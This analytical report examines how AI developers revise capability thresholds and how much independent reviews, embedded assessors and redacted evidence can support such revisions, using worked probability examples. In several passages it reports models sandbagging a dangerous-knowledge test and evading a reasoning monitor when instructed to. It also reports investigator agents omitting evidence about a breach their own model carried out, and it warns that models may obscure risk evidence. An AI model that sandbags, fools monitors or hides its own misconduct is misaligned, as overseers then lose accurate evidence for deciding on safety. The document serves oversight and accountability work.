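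Clark Glymour pointed out a puzzle in 1980. Someone who already knows a fact gives it a probability of 1, so by the usual rules of probability the fact can't change their mind about anything. A common answer is to ask how likely the fact would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. For a threshold, that means asking whether someone who had read both threat models, but not the old trial, would have expected the trial's result more under the new model.

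Even the triggering result can sometimes support a revision. Mayo argues that people often have good reason to believe a claim they built from the data. For example, someone who weighs every pupil in a class and reports the average has built a claim this way, and the method is unlikely to give a badly wrong answer. Likewise, if separate evidence has already shown that a threat model has the right steps, a trial of the new AI model can supply the success rate for one of them, and the developer can recalculate its threshold. The trial supports the new figure for that step but not the threat model itself, which would have been compatible with any figure.

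### How much an outside review is worth

Findings from people with a stake in a revision can be weaker evidence even when those people are honest. They decide which tests to run and when to stop, and they may check a welcome result less carefully than an unwelcome one. The more often they would support loosening a threshold that was already right, the less their support counts as evidence for loosening it.

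Suppose a threshold has a 20% chance of being too strict, which is odds of 0.25. An internal review favours loosening 90% of the time when the threshold is too strict and 60% of the time when it is right. If this review favours loosening, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, a 27% chance. An outside review favours loosening 80% of the time when the threshold is too strict and 10% of the time when it is right. If this review favours loosening instead, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the odds rise from 0.25 to 2, a 67% chance.

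| Review | Favours loosening if the line is too strict | Favours loosening if the line is right | The 20% becomes, if it favours loosening | The 20% becomes, if it opposes loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Outside | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Outside, with the decisive evidence out of reach half the time | 85% | 35% | 38% | 5% |

In this example, the outside reviewers are slightly worse at recognising a threshold that is too strict, perhaps because they know the models less well. Their support is still much stronger evidence that the threshold should be loosened, because they seldom approve a loosening that isn't warranted.

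By the earlier rule, a small loosening may need only a little over 50% confidence, which the outside review provides but the internal review does not. If wrongly loosening the threshold would be 20 times as harmful as wrongly keeping it, the developer needs about 95% confidence, and even two outside reviews with unrelated errors would provide only 94%. Two reviews of the same data would raise confidence less, since a flaw in the data would affect both.

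It matters much more that evidence comes from outside the developer when it supports loosening a threshold than when it supports tightening one. When a review opposes loosening, its source hardly matters, because a company's own staff have little reason to invent an unwelcome finding. For example, OpenAI's admission that it had underestimated its models was credible without outside confirmation.

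A developer's control over publication weakens the evidence from even an unbiased review. Suppose a developer commissions three outside reviews and publishes only one, chosen because it favours loosening the threshold. If the threshold is right and the reviewers' errors are unrelated, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three will favour loosening it. A reader who knows about the selection should be 48% sure that the threshold is too strict, instead of 67%.

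### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but changed none of its conclusions.

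The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. In Mayo's terms, Anthropic's conclusion had not passed a severe test. Anthropic also could not use METR's agreement to justify loosening a threshold, because a finding that depends on limited abilities may not hold for the next model.

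Anthropic also withheld evidence from the public version of its report. After seeing examples that appeared only in the internal version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have overestimated how much harm the monitoring prevents.

The reviewers had no stake in the conclusion, but nearly all their evidence came from Anthropic, which did. They could find weaknesses in the company's reasoning but would have struggled to notice a fact it had left out.

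An earlier review drew on more outside evidence. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and considered the survey weak evidence in any case. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and a lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. This kind of support would be the most useful for a revision, because both the judgement and some of the evidence came from outside the company.

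### Who counts as an independent reviewer

Anthropic's policy sets fairly demanding criteria for external reviewers. They must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and they must have reasons to be candid. Their revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The trust that oversees Anthropic's mission must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

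But the policy requires a full review only when a risk report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. GovAI criticises these narrow conditions and points out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

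The requirement also applies to risk reports, not to changes in the policy, so Anthropic can rewrite a threshold without asking any outside evaluator. The trust could partly make up for this by requesting a review of the section of the August risk report that describes the updated thresholds.

Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. In October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

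Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

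The point about authority is correct. On social ties, Anthropic's criteria rule out relatives and housemates but not friends, though friendship can also make a reviewer reluctant to cause trouble. METR was willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which counts in its favour. Still, in both reviews described above, it accepted the company's conclusion about the level of risk. A good reviewer would do that if the risk was low, but a lenient one might do it regardless. Nobody has measured how often METR would accept a wrong conclusion, the figure that made the outside review in the example so valuable.

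### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, names four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and Transluce will study how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

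Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot due to start in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. But a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

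This last restriction matters for thresholds because a developer often learns before release that a model may have crossed one. At that point, the company has the most reason to reconsider the threshold, and Transluce's findings about the model would reach the board but not the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule helps keep rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which of its employees' statements become public evidence, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused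 to confirm something.

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

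*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit. There is less reason to delay publishing a finding that a threshold is in the wrong place, and a long delay could let a revision take effect before the public learns of the objection.

None of the four assignments is to assess whether OpenAI's capability thresholds are in the right place, but they could still produce relevant evidence. For example, if Apollo found that OpenAI's monitoring would miss a model hiding its intentions, that would weaken any argument for loosening a threshold because monitoring is good.

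### Access and redaction

An evaluator with no stake in the result still depends on the developer for access to its models, records and premises. The developer can also influence the conclusion by setting the scope, even if it never edits the report. For example, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study only one week of the Hugging Face incident.

In the last row of the earlier table, the decisive evidence is outside what the reviewers can see half the time, so they have to rely on the developer's account and judge as the internal review would. Across all cases in that row, the chance that the threshold is too strict rises to 38% when the reviewers support loosening it, instead of 67%. Reviewers can help readers work out which row applies by saying publicly which requests the developer refused.

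Redaction causes a different problem, because readers can't check the reasoning even if the evaluator saw everything. Redactions don't always hide decisive evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, explicitly notes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

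In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She points out that readers who see only a verdict can't tell whether the investigation was any good, so companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She also thinks companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that outsiders would do more good by producing new evidence. Capability thresholds without numbers are just as hard to verify.

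When there is good reason to keep an attack's hardest step secret, a second evaluator could examine the same private evidence without seeing the first evaluator's verdict. If the two agreed, readers would know that the verdict didn't depend on one team's judgement, though both teams could still have overlooked the same thing.

### Evidence that AI systems produce about themselves

Developers and evaluators increasingly use AI systems to examine the records of other AI systems, because there are too many records for people to read. This can undermine source independence even when the people involved have no stake in the outcome.

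According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach with help from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried it out. The investigators had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million other entries to review. The agents repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and were too confident. They may have been careless, but an investigator would find it hard to tell carelessness from a tendency to overlook a model's own misconduct.

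Anthropic asked its Mythos 5 model to check a draft of the August risk report for omissions, misrepresentations and excessive redactions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model had access to internal messages and code, and that its review took 24 minutes and began with a note about its conflict of interest. Such a review can catch contradictions that a person would miss in so much material. It shouldn't count as an outside review, because Anthropic trained the model and the report partly concerned the model's own risks.

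Involving outsiders can expose what an automated search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

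Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the scan works, but with so few incidents, a scan that missed half of all such cases would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four before it designed the wider search, so they are weaker evidence than incidents it had not known about.

Investigators could check the scan better by having outsiders plant realistic incidents in the records, without telling the developer or the model how many there are or what they look like. If the scan found 59 out of 59, investigators could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of incidents like those. A model might still report the planted incidents and conceal the real ones if it could tell them apart.

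Anthropic expects this problem to grow. It warns in its policy that by the time models can automate research, they may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be good at obscuring evidence. It recommends that developers then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. At that stage, the most trustworthy evidence for loosening a threshold will be evidence that the models had no chance to alter, such as laboratory trials whose results people record themselves.

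## Does it matter if a revision comes after a new model's results?

If several thresholds are defensible, a developer that already knows how its new model scored can pick one that allows the model's release. Independent reviewers can check the evidence for that threshold, but they usually don't see the others the developer could have defended.

### Choosing a line after seeing the score

Suppose a developer could reasonably defend any of five thresholds, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of falling below each one. If the developer picks a threshold before testing, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer picks after testing, the model has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of falling below at least one of the five, assuming the five outcomes are independent.

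The choice also makes a pass much less informative. Suppose a harmless model has a 90% chance of falling below each threshold. With one threshold fixed in advance, a harmless model is three times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so someone who began with even odds should become 75% sure the model is harmless. With a free choice among five, a harmless model is almost certain to pass and a dangerous one still passes 83% of the time, so the same person should be only 55% sure.

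Real thresholds overlap, so assuming they are fully independent exaggerates the problem. If the five thresholds amount to two separate ways of judging the model, the chance of a dangerous model passing at least one is 51%. This can happen without anyone cheating. Staff who see a model cross a threshold will look for flaws in that threshold, and they may find real ones, but they would not have looked as hard if the model had stayed below it.

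Tests leave similar room for choice. OpenAI ran four tests of whether Astra could help a novice with a known biological threat, and compared each score with an indicative threshold based on how experts did. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
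|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra is above the indicative threshold on three of the four tests if refusals count as correct, and on two if they don't. OpenAI is considering retiring the last two tests because models may now score too high for them to be useful. Without those two, Astra is above the threshold on one test out of two. If a developer required a majority, its answer would therefore depend on which count it chose. Retiring tests that have become too easy is sensible, but it removes some of the tests on which models look most dangerous.

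OpenAI used the strictest count and treated Astra as High. It had counted refusals the same way in earlier system cards, so readers can be fairly sure that it did not choose the method to suit Astra's scores.

### The case for settling lines early

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers first decide what decision a test will inform, then describe the threat, identify the abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and set the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. Experts who see the results should be able to agree on whether the model has passed that level. Developers should therefore agree on thresholds during the design phase, so that they are "not debated during evaluation". Disagreements at that point do much less damage than disputes over a final assessment.

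The advice rests on the writers' experience at Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models, and they say experiments to check it would be valuable. The risk of selection bias still supports it. Before anyone has a score, people arguing for a stricter or looser threshold can't be sure which one the model will pass, so they can't reliably choose a threshold to get the result they want.

But an early threshold constrains the AI developer only if it is specific. Gekker and colleagues consider the risk that software developers at power plants and similar sites could use AI to attack those sites from inside. In their example, one possible threshold is that the model can write malicious code that spreads through the network and, "with high probability", escapes standard security software. If a model's code then escaped detection in 60% of trials, the experts would still have to debate whether 60%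 is high. OpenAI's requirement that a Critical model can break into "many" hardened systems also leaves the meaning of "many" to be decided after the tests.

### Why Anthropic gave up prespecified tests

Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests it specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. It worried that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too strict, and said that the most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

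In the same revision, Anthropic dropped the required 6× safety buffer between a tested model and the threshold, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six months of improvements after training, or a fourfold increase in "effective compute". It had found that testing every three months left staff too little time to improve the tests.

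These are good reasons to let tests change, and OpenAI's experience with Astra illustrates one of them. Astra got a perfect score on the exploit benchmark, but on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. Because OpenAI wasn't bound to its original test plan, it could add its test of more recent flaws rather than take the perfect score at face value.

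A fixed test may also stop working if models learn to recognise it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, enough to move it from above a 75% pass mark to below it. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately missed. Astra was following instructions, but a model that underperformed without being told to would be most likely to succeed on a test it had learned to recognise.

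New results can even show that the threshold is flawed. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at expert-level scores on written virology questions because it expects a model with such scores to help novices in the laboratory. The developer can't fully check that expectation until a model reaches those scores. The Active Site trial gave some reason to doubt the expectation. If a larger trial confirmed the doubt, the developer should be free to revise the threshold, even though the model's scores prompted the trial.

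Even so, a developer doesn't have to choose its threshold after seeing the model's results. It can keep the threshold fixed while the tests improve, and settle the tests for each model shortly before running them. Anthropic's change also removed a useful safeguard, because board-approved tests would have left a record of what the company planned to measure. Requiring an affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the company, so a danger that no test covers should count against the model. But staff write the case after seeing the results, and can choose which results to emphasise.

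### Astra and OpenAI's promised rewrite

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August, from expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. It announced this the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

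On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment and better reflect what future models can do. It cited the Hugging Face incident, the preliminary evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research. Constantin described the change as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI announced new monitoring and security requirements, but no new wording for any capability threshold.

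On 1 September OpenAI found that Astra met the Critical level. It applied the same two-part definition it had quoted on 7 August, and its announcement linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September. So the old threshold, from April 2025, governed Astra's release, although the model had helped to prompt the rewrite.

OpenAI appears not to have published the rewritten framework by early December. On 28 September it said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training, which may or may not be the same document. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects them after release, but it did not set new thresholds. So OpenAI has changed its practices, but it is too early to say whether the rewrite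 will raise or lower any threshold.

OpenAI could have argued for rating Astra below Critical. Astra's first successful attack on a browser took 29 hours, and the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. At OpenAI's request, Astra adapted the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside company that tests models' cyber abilities, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have cited Irregular's result and insisted on a stricter reading of "many".

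OpenAI did not do so, which counts in its favour, though by September the finding had fewer downsides for the company than it would have had earlier. OpenAI had already told the public that Astra might be Critical and had spent several weeks preparing the safeguards. It released the model two days after making the finding.

The rewrite could still loosen the requirements for OpenAI's later models. If it raises the Critical level to just above Astra's abilities, a successor of similar ability would no longer need protection during development. When OpenAI publishes the new wording, it should therefore say how Astra would rate under it.

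### Revisions and the releases beside them

The table lists the main revisions by Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, plus OpenAI's announced rewrite. It pairs each with a major model that the same company released at about the same time.

| Date | Change | Model released close to it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic ends prespecified tests; self-replication becomes a checkpoint | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
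| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic adds help for state weapons programmes and splits its research threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion and reduces its levels to High and Critical | o3, April 2025 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
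| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic redefines automated research | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic rewords novel weapons | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic narrows automated research | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 |

All eight completed revisions came in the same month as a major release or in a neighbouring month. The companies release models so often that this timing alone is not suspicious. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 and Mythos Preview, with at most two calendar months between one release month and the next, so every month in that period either had a release or was next to one that did.

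Five of the eight revisions came in the same month as a release. If 5 months in 12 contain a release, as they did for Anthropic that year, five or more of eight revisions would match by chance about 20% of the time. Counting smaller models would make matches more common. Whoever compiles such a table chooses which releases to include, and choosing after seeing the dates can make the timing look more or less suspicious.

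Honest developers may also revise their policies around releases more often than expected by chance. Staff reread a policy when they have to apply it, and they often notice unclear wording when applying it to a capable new model. Suppose a developer that fits its thresholds to its results would revise in a release month 80% of the time, and an honest one 60% of the time. A revision in a release month is then only about 1.3 times as likely if the developer is fitting its thresholds, which justifies little more than asking when it learned the results.

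A long gap between a revision and a release doesn't prove good faith either. OpenAI had its first strong evidence about Astra four weeks before it released the model, and another company might have such evidence months ahead. The date of the release matters less than when the results arrived and whether the revision changed what the company had to do.

By that standard, the change of May 2025 raises a more serious question than most of the others. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its ASL-3 protections, so the company narrowed its security standard in the same month it first had to meet that standard. Anthropic had a substantive argument for excluding the insiders, and it might have reached the same conclusion with no release approaching. Readers could better judge how much the timing mattered if they knew whether the protections for Opus 4 also satisfied the earlier wording.

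The timing of Google DeepMind's revisions gives less reason for suspicion. They came about nine, seven and seven months apart, and the company has promised a review at least once a year. A developer that revises on a fixed schedule can't pick a convenient time to do it, though it could still word the changes in its own favor.

### What the remedies would prove

If a developer judges the model that prompted a revision by the old threshold, it can't have revised the threshold to get that model through. This doesn't show that the new threshold is right, and the developer may still benefit when it releases its next model. Keeping the old threshold for the current model is also fairly cheap. If that threshold was too strict, keeping it would cost $50 million a year in the earlier example, or $25 million if a successor replaced the model after six months. If the old threshold was too lax, the developer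 should apply the new one immediately. The safest rule is to hold the model that prompted the revision to whichever threshold is stricter.

Reporting the model's result under both thresholds would show whether the revision changed how the model is treated. If the result is above both or below both, the timing matters much less, at least for that model. If it is above the old threshold and below the new one, the model's treatment depends entirely on the revision, so readers can concentrate on the reasons for it, though they still have to decide which threshold is right.

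OpenAI did something similar with the tests for Critical biological ability in Astra's system card. It retired two of its three tests, added three new ones and reported the results of the retired tests "a final time". Astra scored below the Critical level on all four current tests. OpenAI said the indicative threshold for the test it kept was preliminary, and it expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. The four results are much stronger evidence if OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tests before seeing Astra's scores than if it set them afterwards.

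Reporting under both versions is harder when a revision changes the categories. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, whereas the April 2025 framework allows it to release High models with adequate safeguards. Unlike the new ratings, the old ratings for release counted safeguards, so a change of label from medium to High doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more dangerous. For a model such as o3, a full comparison would include its abilities before safeguards, the risk that remains after them, and a rating for persuasion, which only the old framework tracked.

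The strongest remedy is to write down in advance what evidence would move the threshold, and how far. For example, a developer might say that it will raise a weapons threshold by one step if a trial shows that a model at that level multiplies novices' success at the hardest laboratory step by less than 1.3. If the trial later finds this, the developer can show that it didn't choose the rule to fit the result, though the trial would still have to be sound. In the opening example, the chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model would fall from 83% back to 30%.

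OpenAI took a small step in this direction when it treated Astra as High for biology and said that further laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It named the kind of evidence that could reverse its judgement, but not what the studies would have to find. That judgement also concerned one model, whereas a rule for moving a threshold would affect every later model.

No developer can predict all the evidence that might justify changing a threshold. A developer that refused to consider unforeseen evidence could not correct mistakes that only a new model can reveal. A reasonable compromise is to accept unforeseen evidence for loosening a threshold only after an outside review, and to apply the looser threshold only to later models.

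### What counts as "before"

A promise to fix thresholds before a model's results are known is difficult to enforce, because the results arrive gradually. Developers test unfinished versions throughout training and can use the scores to predict how the finished model will do. Anthropic's 2024 revision called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance on the same tasks. A developer could therefore set its threshold months before the final tests and still have a good idea of whether the model will cross it.

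A developer could apply a new threshold only to models whose training starts after the threshold is published, but there may be no clear starting date. OpenAI noted in April 2025 that it could sometimes improve its models without a major new training run. Early results from one model also help a developer predict the next model's results.

The developer therefore needs a dated record of its rules and results. The record should include the wording of the threshold, the planned tests, the scores that would count as a crossing, and when staff first saw each result. If publishing the record would help attackers, an outside body could hold it, or the developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but when the developer later releases the document, anyone can use the hash to check that it has not changed.

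A hash proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A developer could publish hashes of five different thresholds and later reveal the one that its model passed, which would bring back the 83% problem. To prevent this, the developer should number its records and eventually disclose all of them, or let an auditor see them from the start.

Current rules require much less. Anthropic may publish a change to its policy on the day it takes effect, without advance notice. California's law gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change. OpenAI took 28 days to go from doubting that Astra was below the Critical level to releasing it. A company moving at that speed could see a result, change its framework and release the model before the law required it to publish the change.

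## How well supported were the changes to Anthropic's automated-research threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI systems that do the work of building better AI systems. If they did it well enough, dangerous new abilities could arrive faster than people could assess them. Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024, changed it four times in the next 21 months, and declared it met four months after the last change.

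| Version | What counts as crossing | Direction | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or one year brings, or will bring, two years of average 2018–2024 progress | Tighter (new threshold) | Rapid advances could outpace its ability to assess risks |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now separated into a lower level (replacing a junior researcher) and an upper level (doubling progress) | Unclear | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
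| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Looser (lower level dropped) | None specific to this threshold in the changelog |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles compared with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | Unclear | To "better reflect our underlying intent" |
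| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest extended rate from before AI helped much | Looser | Steady progress should not count |

The July version was still the latest on 6 November, when Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) compared it with the evidence about Anthropic's progress.

### Two levels become one

Only the October 2024 and March 2025 versions came with an estimate of past progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which kept the 2024 figures, estimated that "effective" training compute, which counts both better methods and more computing power, grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic multiplied three yearly gains: 4.2-fold from larger training runs, 2.8-fold from more efficient algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Two years at that rate give about 1,200-fold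 growth (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

Anthropic cited published research for the gains from computing power and algorithms, but called the gain from improvements made after training an "informal estimate". If that gain were twofold, the threshold would be about 550-fold growth a year, less than half of Anthropic's figure. The threshold was therefore uncertain, but outsiders could see which number to dispute.

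The March 2025 version was also flawed because it measured improvement in the world's most capable model regardless of the cause. A rival that spent enormous sums on computing power could have triggered the threshold without any help from AI.

Under that version, Anthropic promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Since February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has instead treated the research threshold as crossed when the company determines that a model could double the pace, so unresolved doubt no longer counts as a crossing.

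In the same revision, Anthropic dropped the lower level. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had reached that level. The lower level had required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. A new threshold for sabotage by AI systems covers part of the same danger, but Anthropic published no evidence that a model able to replace a junior researcher was less dangerous than the company had thought. It also wrote that adding "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds might be sensible, although it had just removed an earlier one.

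The evidence on current models was limited. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders therefore could not tell how close the models were to either level when Anthropic dropped the lower one.

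### A new baseline in April

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) fixed the flaw about causes. Since April 2026, a doubling has counted only if AI, rather than more staff or computing power, has plausibly caused much of it. Anthropic also added a separate way to cross the threshold, which applies if models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. In the changelog, Anthropic described the revision's changes as "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that the new definition of this threshold involved "some substantive changes".

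The most substantive change was to the baseline, which went from the historical average rate of progress to the rate Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. Suppose progress on some index of ability averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024. The old threshold, at twice that rate, would be 20. If larger budgets would have raised progress to 15 points a year by 2026 even without AI, the new threshold is 30. If progress would have slowed to 7 because ideas had become harder to find, the new threshold is 14. Nobody can observe the rate without AI, and the policy gives no estimate of it, so it is unclear whether the April change raised or lowered the threshold.

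The results from new models were ambiguous too. Mythos Preview, which came out that month, scored 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's internal index. The trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, a less capable model released afterward, was back on the old trend.

### Why steady progress stopped counting

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, made the test for a doubling harder to pass. Let A be the actual rate of progress, B the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and F the fastest rate it had observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. In April the test was

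A ≥ 2 × B.

Since July it has been

A ≥ 2 × B and A ≥ 2 × F.

Every trend that passes the July test also passes the April one, but some trends pass only the April test, so the change can only delay a crossing. Anthropic also now requires that the trend seem "likely to lead" to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it.

Anthropic said it had discussed a case in which overall progress is constant or slowing, yet dramatically faster than it would be without AI. It decided that this case should not meet the threshold, because if a slowdown from other causes keeps offsetting the acceleration from AI, the trend may continue. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that speed up research further. Anthropic admits this idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

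To test the argument, suppose progress was 10 points a year before AI helped. Suppose also that human-driven gains then shrink as the easy ideas run out, while AI's contribution doubles every year.

| Year | Progress without AI | Added by AI | Total | Total compared with no AI | April test | July test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 1.2 times | Below | Below |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 1.4 times | Below | Below |
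| 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2.5 times | Crossed | Below |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 7 times | Crossed | Below |
| 5 | 1 | 24 | 25 | 25 times | Crossed | Crossed |

For three years the total doesn't change, while AI's share of it grows from 15% to 60%. The April test detects this in the third year. The July test detects it only in the fifth, unless Anthropic predicts the acceleration earlier, because an expected doubling also counts. A developer that extrapolates from three flat years is unlikely to predict it.

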